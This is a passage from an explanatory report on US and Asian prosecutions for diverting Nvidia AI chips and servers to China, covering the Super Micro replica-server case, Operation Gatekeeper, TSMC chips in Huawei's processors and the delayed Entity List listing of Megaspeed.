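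The alleged values total a little over $3 billion, and about four-fifths of that comes from one case, the Super Micro orders. By October 2026, at least three of the 17 defendants had pleaded guilty.

These investigations moved quickly by the standards of export enforcement. In the Janford, Thai and Super Micro cases, charges came between two and three years after the schemes allegedly began, while BIS usually takes four to five years to close a case. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of the chip cases, because charges come well before a case closes. It also omits slower investigations that have not led to charges, such as Commerce's inquiry into Megaspeed, which began in 2024 and is still open.

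### Super Micro and the replica servers

Prosecutors in New York filed a sealed indictment on 17 March 2026 against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). One defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, had co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and ran business development. The others were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

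The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for the company's own use. The defendants and the executives prepared false records so Super Micro would approve the orders. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The group used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

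Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a sum that news reports often describe as the amount diverted. The prosecutors' figure for servers that went to China is at least $510 million, and it covers only late April to mid-May 2025. At $300,000 each, the price in the invented case earlier, that would be about 1,700 servers in roughly three weeks. A new US rule was due to require licences for large chip exports to most countries from 15 May, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. The servers may have been rushed out to beat the deadline, but this is a guess.

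When Super Micro's compliance staff came to audit Company-1's stock in August 2025, many of the real servers had allegedly gone. The group had put thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real machines, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. It then allegedly used some of these copies to deceive the US government. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker unpacked them in a rented warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Prosecutors date this to December 2025 and say Sun also lied to the Commerce officer who inspected the stock, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports.

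A buyer who has kept or copied the serial-number stickers can pass the most obvious form of inspection, in which an officer picks serial numbers from the export records and asks to see those machines. That inspection will catch a buyer who has nothing to show, but to catch one who has the stickers, the officer has to establish that the machines carrying them are real. This takes more time and usually some technical help.

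But the replicas may also have made it easier for prosecutors to prove that the conduct was wilful. A seller who ships to the wrong customer can say that he misread the rules, but that excuse is harder to defend if he moved serial numbers onto an empty case the day before an inspection. Film of him doing so is also better evidence than an ambiguous email.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, under an agreement with prosecutors, to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The first three counts match the March charges, and the obstruction count is new. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

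Sun's guilty plea establishes only his own guilt, because prosecutors cannot offer one defendant's plea as proof that another committed the crime. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors could call Sun as a witness if he is willing or his agreement requires it, and Liaw's lawyers could then ask the jury to consider what Sun gained by testifying.

### The company's position

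Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day the court unsealed the indictment, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) announced that the company had put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. The statement said that the alleged conduct went against company policies and that the company had been cooperating with the investigation. Liaw later resigned from the board.

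Prosecutors' account partly supports the company. They say the defendants forged records to get orders past Super Micro's compliance staff and built the replicas to deceive that staff, which would make the company a victim. But the man they accuse of directing the scheme was a founder and director of the company. Neither the regulations nor the charges settle whether his knowledge counts as the company's.

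Two independent directors then ran an internal investigation. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *美超微完成獨立調查、強化出口合規機制 3人涉違反美出口管制法遭訴* that they hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in forensic accountants from AlixPartners. The team reviewed sales to the customer in the indictment and to some other buyers of controlled products. In August 2026 the company announced that it had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the diversion or that Super Micro had sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties or places.

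These findings could all be accurate and the whole indictment could still be true. The finding about "current" managers excludes Liaw, who had left, and the one about direct sales to known restricted parties does not cover sales through a company that hides the real buyer, which is what prosecutors allege. The company also dismissed or took other action against staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, according to Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation*. It did not say publicly that these employees had helped to divert anything, but the review evidently found problems beyond the three people in the indictment.

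### Catching chips before they leave

In Operation Gatekeeper, agents intercepted some of the goods before they were exported. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The case concerns at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips that the group exported or tried to export. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The shipping papers described the contents as generic computer parts, so a customs officer who trusted them would have had no reason to look for a licence.

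Investigators used an undercover agent, and the government seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Even if all of that had been chips, it would be less than a third of the $160 million. An undercover agent who enters a scheme early enough can keep a larger share of the goods from being diverted, because he can let the deal proceed while holding back the shipment, as in the Pervez steel case.

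Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* alleges that Yuan discussed giving the authorities false information about who would ultimately receive the goods. He also allegedly helped organise sham inspections, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Both men were in custody when prosecutors announced the case in December 2025. Hsu was free on bond and faced up to ten years in prison.

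That same day, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The news site CyberScoop contrasted this with the prosecutors' argument that Chinese access to such chips would fundamentally undermine national security. The new policy did not legalise past shipments, and Hsu had already pleaded guilty. But lawyers for Yuan and Gong, who had not pleaded guilty, could now make the same kind of argument that Loral could make after the 1998 satellite waiver.

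In the Janford Realtor case, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, and the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* lists charges including money laundering. Raymond, who lived in Alabama, allegedly sold Nvidia chips to the others through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that prosecutors call a front. The chips went to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Courthouse News reports that the group allegedly exported 400 chips and received more than $3.89 million from entities in China, and that law enforcement disrupted two further shipments.

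Accounts disagree about which chips reached China. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that at least 50 H200 chips arrived there, along with batches of H100s. Prosecutors describe the 400 exported chips as A100s, an older model. The difference matters for judging the harm, because an H200 is several times faster than an A100 at much AI work. It may matter less for the verdict, since exporting either to China required a licence.

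### Rebuilding a shipment afterwards

American agents can't seize or count chips that are already in China, so they have to reconstruct the sale from other evidence. In the ALX Solutions case, they used payments, export papers and phones. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with knowingly exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

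ALX, a Californian company, shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders move goods for other people and have little use for AI chips themselves. The firms that supposedly bought the chips never paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including a $1 million payment in January 2024. The Department of Justice alleges that in December 2024 ALX falsely described a shipment containing chips that needed a licence. Citing the complaint, Reuters reported that a US export control officer in Singapore could not confirm that one consignment had arrived, and that the declared buyer did not exist at its address.

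This evidence suggests that the stated destination was false, but it does not show what Geng and Yang knew. To show their knowledge, prosecutors rely on messages from phones that agents seized, in which the two allegedly discussed sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

The Earthmade Computer case is more recent, and less of it is public. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, 38, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on three counts involving more than $300 million of servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and sent the servers through third countries. The US attorney's office spoke of shipments to China, while an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Selling to the state would be more serious, but prosecutors would not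 need to prove it to convict him of exporting without a licence.

### TSMC's chips in Huawei's products

One of the largest suspected diversions is excluded from the count of 17 because it concerns a manufacturer and has led to no criminal charge. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after the United States extended its controls to foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor.

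In October 2024, TSMC told the Commerce Department that a chip it had made had been found in a Huawei product. It also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo said it had obeyed the law and had no business relationship with Huawei. In November, Commerce sent TSMC a private letter ordering it to halt shipments of certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List and tightened the checks chip factories must make on new customers.

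The government used its faster measures within about three months but took longer to resolve whether to impose a penalty. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, a figure that would follow from a maximum penalty of twice the value of the sales. The penalties BIS counted for 2025 totaled much less, so it did not impose one that large that year. TSMC has said that it obeys the law and is cooperating.

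The physical evidence here is much better than in the server cases, because a chip carries its maker's design in its layers, which can't be peeled off like a label. Once TechInsights had opened the processor, it was settled that TSMC had made the chip, and the argument moved to who had ordered it, for whom, and what TSMC could have known.

Critics argue that TSMC should have been suspicious. A chip manufacturer has the complete layout of every chip it makes, and TSMC had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei before the controls, so it could in principle have compared the two designs. But chips for the same purpose can look alike for innocent reasons, and a front company can alter a design enough to hide its origin. To show knowledge, BIS would first have to determine whether the resemblance was close enough to put TSMC on notice, which is a technical question.

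### Singapore and Taiwan

Two Asian governments have brought cases under their own laws. Singapore's began with an anonymous tip. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, including two executives of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singaporean data-centre company. The men allegedly told suppliers that servers would stay with the declared user, while intending to pass them on. The transactions were worth about $390 million. A minister said that the suppliers included Dell and Super Micro, and that the government knew the servers had gone to Malaysia but was trying to find out whether that was their final destination.

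Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its prosecutors can bring fraud charges against someone who lied to a seller to get servers. They then do not have to show that a chip reached China, which is the hardest part of a diversion case. The evidence of the lie is in order forms and emails, many of them held by suppliers who have good reason to cooperate.

The alleged Super Micro route ran through Taiwan, which is also home to two of the three defendants. In May 2026 Super Micro announced that its work with the Taiwanese authorities had led to three arrests. When the inquiry drew attention again in early July, the company said it was cooperating and was not a target. It said any misconduct was by individual employees, whom it had suspended (Chen 2026, *Supermicro*). Taiwanese prosecutors brought indictments in August. The United States has no extradition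 treaty with Taiwan, so a suspect who stays in Taiwan may face trial only there.

### What should the sellers have noticed?

American prosecutors have so far charged intermediaries. Of the 17 defendants, 16 are individuals and the other is Hsu's small company. No chip designer or large server builder is among them, although two of the defendants worked for one. This has led to a dispute about whether the big suppliers were deceived or did not check carefully enough.

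The seller questioned the buyer in the case of the Thai companies. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in the name of a Thai firm, for about $170 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, 600 of the servers held chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. The following January he paid more than $20 million and asked the seller to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, into emails about a compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai firm on the list, according to court papers cited in Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026).

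The seller therefore learned more from the names on an email than from a signed promise. A certificate is weak protection against diversion because a dishonest buyer will sign almost anything. It is more useful afterwards, when prosecutors can present it as evidence of a specific lie and who told it. All three defendants are charged with conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors do not have to show that any server arrived in China.

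Super Micro's alleged red flags were larger. At $300,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, which would draw roughly 80 megawatts before cooling. Running them would require a very big data centre and a large electricity contract. One of the red flags that BIS published in May 2025 is a data centre that cannot show it has enough power, cooling or space for its chips. The auditors who visited that August found what appeared to be servers stored in warehouses. AI servers lose value quickly, so a business that has spent billions on them has a strong reason to switch them on.

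A buyer could have an innocent reason to take delivery before its building is finished, since chips were scarce and customers were ordering early. Compliance staff would also have found it hard to reject an important customer whom a founder of the company supported. The duty to inquire would still apply, but this shows why a check that depends on junior staff questioning a director's sales is likely to fail.

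In the smaller cases, nobody at the manufacturer may have seen a warning. ALX and Janford were American companies. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, and the manufacturer may see only an ordinary-sized order from a domestic reseller. The bank could see money coming from China, and the freight firm could see boxes going to Malaysia, but none of these facts is suspicious by itself. Janford's name might have raised a question, since estate agents seldom need AI chips, but the supplier in the best position to ask was Raymond, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part.

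FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, cites the Super Micro indictment as evidence that companies cannot be left to police themselves. The allegations partly support that view, because the group is said to have set up thousands of fake servers for an audit by Super Micro. But it allegedly prepared the same replicas for a government inspection four months later, so putting officials in charge would not by itself have solved the problem.

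Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo responded to such criticism after the Janford charges. He said that the company's export controls were "rigorous" and covered even second-hand sales of older chips, as Maruccia reports. He argued that the size and complexity of data centres make smuggling equipment for them extremely difficult and risky, and added that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

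Refusing repairs does make smuggled chips less valuable, because large clusters have regular faults and an owner who cannot get parts or software help will lose some capacity. But buyers in China have evidently been willing to accept that loss. Sun has since admitted conspiring to smuggle servers there, and if the indictment is right, half a billion dollars' worth went in about three weeks. Rizzo's point about support also concerns chips that have already arrived, while the critics are asking what sellers check before shipping them.

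Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in any of these cases, but the lack of charges is weak evidence that the company was careful, since a supplier can be far too trusting without knowing that a buyer plans to divert its goods. BIS's inquiry into TSMC could show how much the agency expects a manufacturer to find out about its customers.

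## Why did Megaspeed stay unrestricted for so long while under investigation?

Megaspeed International, the Singapore data-centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware while US officials suspected some of it was ending up in China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 but did not put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Until that month, suppliers needed no licence to ship AI chips to its sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, unless they knew the chips would go on to China. By early December 2026 no government had charged Megaspeed with an offence, and the company denies wrongdoing.

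### A customer under suspicion

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That November, a company belonging to Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed, sold Megaspeed to its present Singaporean owner, and Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner four days later, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*, the fullest public timeline of the case. The ownership mattered because a company headquartered in China could not have bought the Nvidia chips.

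In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba, which US rules then allowed. Investigators therefore had to find out whether the chips themselves had moved, because Megaspeed's large orders and Chinese customer were not evidence of diversion.

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of doubts about how much the company was buying. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic article that relays New York Times reporting, describes Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. Officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection, and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. Boxed equipment is easy to ship elsewhere, but a data centre still under construction would also have plenty of it.

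According to the same article, US officials then told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about their concerns. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports a different account from Singapore's home affairs ministry, which says the country first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025. By then Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating the company for four months over possible false declarations about server purchases.

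Megaspeed sped up its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a chip-licensing rule was due to take effect. BIS then chose not to enforce the rule. An honest buyer would also have had reason to buy before that date. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

On 24 June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officials present and interviewed Alice Huang. The police questioned her the same day and took her passport. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, later testified that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed and felt that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

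Nvidia did not announce the block. In October 2025 it said that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, and that the US government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed. Both statements may have been true, but neither mentioned that Nvidia had itself stopped selling to the company. In November Jensen Huang told Bloomberg Television that Nvidia had sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion.

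Senators questioned Huang about that interview on 3 December 2026. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. Both answers concern what Nvidia believed, but the export rules also count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. The boxes that Megaspeed seemed reluctant to show were at least a reason to ask more questions.

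### How the case moved to the Justice Department

Jensen Huang testified that Alice Huang called him after Singapore detained her, and that he then asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whether he knew anything about it. Teter described wider involvement by the company. He said he had learned by email of a meeting where Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer and two Nvidia executives discussed her detention. He understood that Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

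Teter asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the agency was involved in her detention. In August 2025 he also emailed the Commerce investigators, saying Kessler had authorised him to contact them. NDTV Profit, relaying a New York Times report, says the message unsettled the investigators, who declined to meet Nvidia. Kessler then told them to continue strictly according to the rules, according to a Commerce official quoted in the report. It also reports that officials worried the department's dealings with Nvidia could compromise the case, and that the Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and hand over the case.

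Sources disagree about when the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation. In their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said only that it was after the June check. The Business Times puts the takeover in September 2025, whereas Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* reports that Commerce's inquiry stopped suddenly in late 2025. Both could be right if Justice took over in September and Commerce's agents stopped work some weeks later.

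On 7 July 2025, Singapore asked the US government for help getting information from Super Micro for its inquiries into Megaspeed and other companies. It repeated the request to the Justice Department in September and several times after that. In November 2026, Singapore said that it had received only limited information or assistance, and that Super Micro's cooperation had also been limited.

Super Micro replied that it had voluntarily provided information and engaged with all of Singapore's requests, and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* If that is true, Super Micro's records would have been less useful against Megaspeed than against the other companies. When asked about its response to Singapore, the Justice Department did not explain it and referred to its announcement of the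 Super Micro arrests in March, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from returning to Singapore. She left that day. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

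### The chips that Nvidia had not counted

In November 2025, Bloomberg compared Malaysian and Indonesian trade records with the number of chips Nvidia had told the US government it saw in Megaspeed's data centres. The records showed that Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips than that. Most of the difference was in "Bianca boards", circuit boards that carry chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

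After Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia staff visited separate Megaspeed warehouses. An Nvidia official said the staff had confirmed that Bianca boards were there, but would not say how many there were, or where and when Megaspeed would use them. The boards had arrived more than six months earlier. It is unclear whether Nvidia had known about the warehouses.

The discovery is hard to interpret because the official refused to say how many chips the warehouses held. Suppose the gap was 30,000 chips. If the warehouses held 29,000, the other 1,000 might be a counting error, but if they held 5,000, another 25,000 would still be unaccounted for. Like an inventory difference at a nuclear plant, a shortfall that large would call for an investigation but would not prove theft.

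The discrepancy shows that Nvidia based its public assurances on an incomplete count. In October and again on 15 November, the company said its visits confirmed that the chips were where they were supposed to be, but visits to data centres alone could not confirm this for chips stored elsewhere. It was also odd for Megaspeed to store chips for so long when it could have been renting them out. But neither the discrepancy nor the long storage proves that any chips went to China.

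Nvidia's sales block also didn't stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips through another company. In November 2025, five months after the block, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips in servers from a company that assembles Nvidia hardware. The chips were part of shipments worth $787 million and were enough to fill about 244 of Nvidia's large server racks, which hold 72 each.

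Nvidia says it refuses to approve a sale if the assembler names a blocked company as the customer. This check works only if the assembler names the customer, and Teter indicated in testimony that Nvidia "may not have communicated the sales block" to assemblers. An assembler that had not heard of the block, and did not find Megaspeed on any government restriction list, had no obvious reason to turn it away. The shipments were therefore probably lawful unless somebody involved knew the chips would go on to China. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has also asked whether the block covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

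Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

### Nvidia hardware in Shanghai

Later evidence came from a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. On 13 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company she had founded obtained smuggled Nvidia chips that were used there. Mohan's *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* recounts that, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, some of the servers had first gone to Aperia Cloud Services, another Singaporean company. If so, those servers may never have passed through Megaspeed. Singapore's police had announced in July 2026 that three Aperia companies would face fraud charges.

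Two weeks later Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at the same site. A firm called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a server rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the bank's filing listed the rack's serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack (The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). Gigabyte would not identify the original buyer and said it complies with the law.

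The filing is strong evidence that a forbidden rack reached China, because a borrower would gain little by inventing a serial number that matched a real product. The filing's link to Megaspeed is weaker. According to Gill's *Jensen Huang Said Blackwell Racks Wouldn't Fit In A 'Pocket Or Backpack'*, Shanghai Shuoyao provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent hardware to the site. Gigabyte's sales records could show who first bought the rack. If the buyer was Megaspeed or one of its subsidiaries, the government could question the company about a specific, traceable rack, but would still have to establish who moved it.

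Li Ming, one of the three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025, is another possible link. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* relays a Wall Street Journal report that he helped run Megaspeed. He is charged with lying to Super Micro about who would use its servers. The charges do not mention Megaspeed, and he is free on bail.

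### What the listing covers

On 23 November 2026 Commerce listed Megaspeed and six affiliates: Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that any had taken place. BIS will by default refuse licences to supply these companies. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

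In its defence, Megaspeed says inspections by Nvidia and by the US and Malaysian authorities found no violations. It also hired a US law firm to count its chips. Alibaba disputes the listing of the affiliate it owns.

McGuire argues that the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors, because Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation. An ordinary listing restricts only items subject to US export rules. Footnote 4 extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods whose makers used American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so McGuire thinks the ordinary listing doesn't cover them. He says the omission could be an oversight or deliberate.

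Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* convincingly replies that a separate provision already applies US rules to advanced AI chips wherever they are made. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it amended the rules on 19 November. The same amendments required a licence to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so Megaspeed would have needed one anyway, but before the listing it could have hoped to get it. The missing footnote probably matters more for weaker processors, networking chips and other foreign-made equipment, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy.

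The listing does not remove the hardware Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade ministry went further on this point by saying it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies.

### Why the restriction took so long

Seventeen months passed between the June 2025 check and the listing. For the first few months, BIS ran the case and could have proposed a listing. The Justice Department then took the lead, and the reasons for the delay may differ between the two periods.

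| Explanation | Summer 2025, with BIS in charge | Autumn 2025 to November 2026, with Justice in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a criminal case | Weak, since Justice had not yet taken over | Plausible at first, weaker once the inquiry was public |
| Influence by Nvidia | Possible from August, but unproven | Unproven |
| Trade policy | Possible | Strong, since BIS reportedly listed no company at all |
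| Weak evidence | Plausible | Explains the lack of charges better than the lack of a listing |
| Slow cooperation between governments | Weak | Weak for the listing, stronger for charges |

Protecting the criminal case is the explanation that best fits the reported request to pause. Prosecutors often ask BIS to delay public steps that could alert suspects or reveal evidence. But Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive, and The New York Times made it public on 9 October. A listing also discloses much less evidence than a contested civil case. Commerce eventually listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open, so the two were clearly compatible by then, though prosecutors may already have gathered what they needed.

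Even if secrecy ruled out a public listing, BIS could have sent Nvidia and the server makers private "is informed" letters about Megaspeed. Nvidia said in October and November 2025 that the government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed. It also says BIS gave it explicit permission to supply Megaspeed with replacements for failed parts. Officials may have held off so they could keep watching the purchases, but they have not said so publicly. If so, they let 17,544 chips through in one month.

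The evidence that Nvidia influenced the investigation is that its lawyer approached the investigators with the apparent backing of Kessler, their agency's head, and that Commerce's work stopped afterwards. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, pairs the two events. But the investigators refused the meeting, and no evidence has emerged that Kessler told them to share information or change their findings. The case was reportedly transferred because officials feared that contact with Nvidia might compromise it, which is also evidence against influence. Nvidia's approach could therefore have delayed a restriction even if nobody gave in to it.

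Jensen Huang had a clear conflict of interest. He testified that he began an affair with Alice Huang in the second half of 2024 and learned of the government's investigation at some point that year. When he asked his general counsel about her detention, he was using the company's legal department to ask about someone he was personally involved with. The suspicion that she worked for Chinese intelligence remains disputed, and Reuters could not verify it, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026). The conflict existed whether or not the suspicion is true. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

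Nvidia says that, as an American company, it consults Commerce officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". House Democrats asked Commerce to provide documents about these contacts by 1 December (Hindustan Times, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*). At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

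Trade policy explains the second period better. According to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in July 2026 that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. This halt affected every candidate, so evidence about Megaspeed cannot explain it. On 30 October 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce, under which Washington suspended, for a year, a rule extending the list's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Officials may have avoided new listings to protect that truce, although Commerce has not given this as its reason. The halt cannot explain why Megaspeed stayed unlisted in the summer of 2025, when BIS was still listing companies. However, Malaysia was lobbying Washington over chip controls that July, and the administration then shelved a draft rule on exports to Malaysia and Thailand.

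Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported listing Megaspeed "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen". Senator Maria Cantwell said the warnings to Commerce began in the autumn of 2025.

Bessent's explanation is incomplete because Commerce is only one member of the committee, which adds companies by majority vote (Federal Register, 2024). The three member agencies that Bessent named would have had three of five votes if the Treasury took part, but without it they would have had two of four, which is not a majority. The Trade Representative has no vote. Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS publishes the rule that puts a listing into effect, but any member could have proposed adding Megaspeed. Neither Bessent nor Commerce has said publicly whether one did.

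Weak evidence is a good explanation for the lack of charges. American officials had suspicions in 2024 but no proof, and Singapore's police could not build a case against Alice Huang in a year. But a listing requires much less evidence than a charge. By June 2025 the government knew about the boxed equipment and the scale of the purchases, and Nvidia had stopped selling. That autumn Bloomberg's comparison added tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia had not counted. A committee could reasonably have seen a significant risk well before November 2026, even if it thought Megaspeed was probably innocent.

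Slow cooperation between governments also affects charges more than it affects listing. Singapore needed American records to test whether buyers had lied to their suppliers, and US prosecutors would need foreign records to trace the chips beyond Singapore. But the committee could list Megaspeed without any other government's consent.

The timing of the listing suggests that publicity played a large part in ending the delay. The listing came ten days after both Bessent's remark and Bloomberg's first report on the smuggled chips in Shanghai, and three days after Senator Pete Ricketts promoted a bill to force a decision within 30 days. Bloomberg's report may also have strengthened the case, so political pressure was not necessarily the only cause.

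Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, could explain much of this. The two departments praised his leadership in their joint statement but did not say why Megaspeed had stayed off the list. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

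## Could AI chips be accounted for as nuclear material is?

In one respect, AI chips are much easier to account for than uranium. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, and newer ones also hold a unique cryptographic key that can be used to verify their identity. Uranium can be used up or left behind in pipes during processing, but a chip stays whole when it is used. A nuclear plant has to allow for measurement error when it compares its measured stock with its books, but a data centre could count its chips exactly, and the count should match its records.

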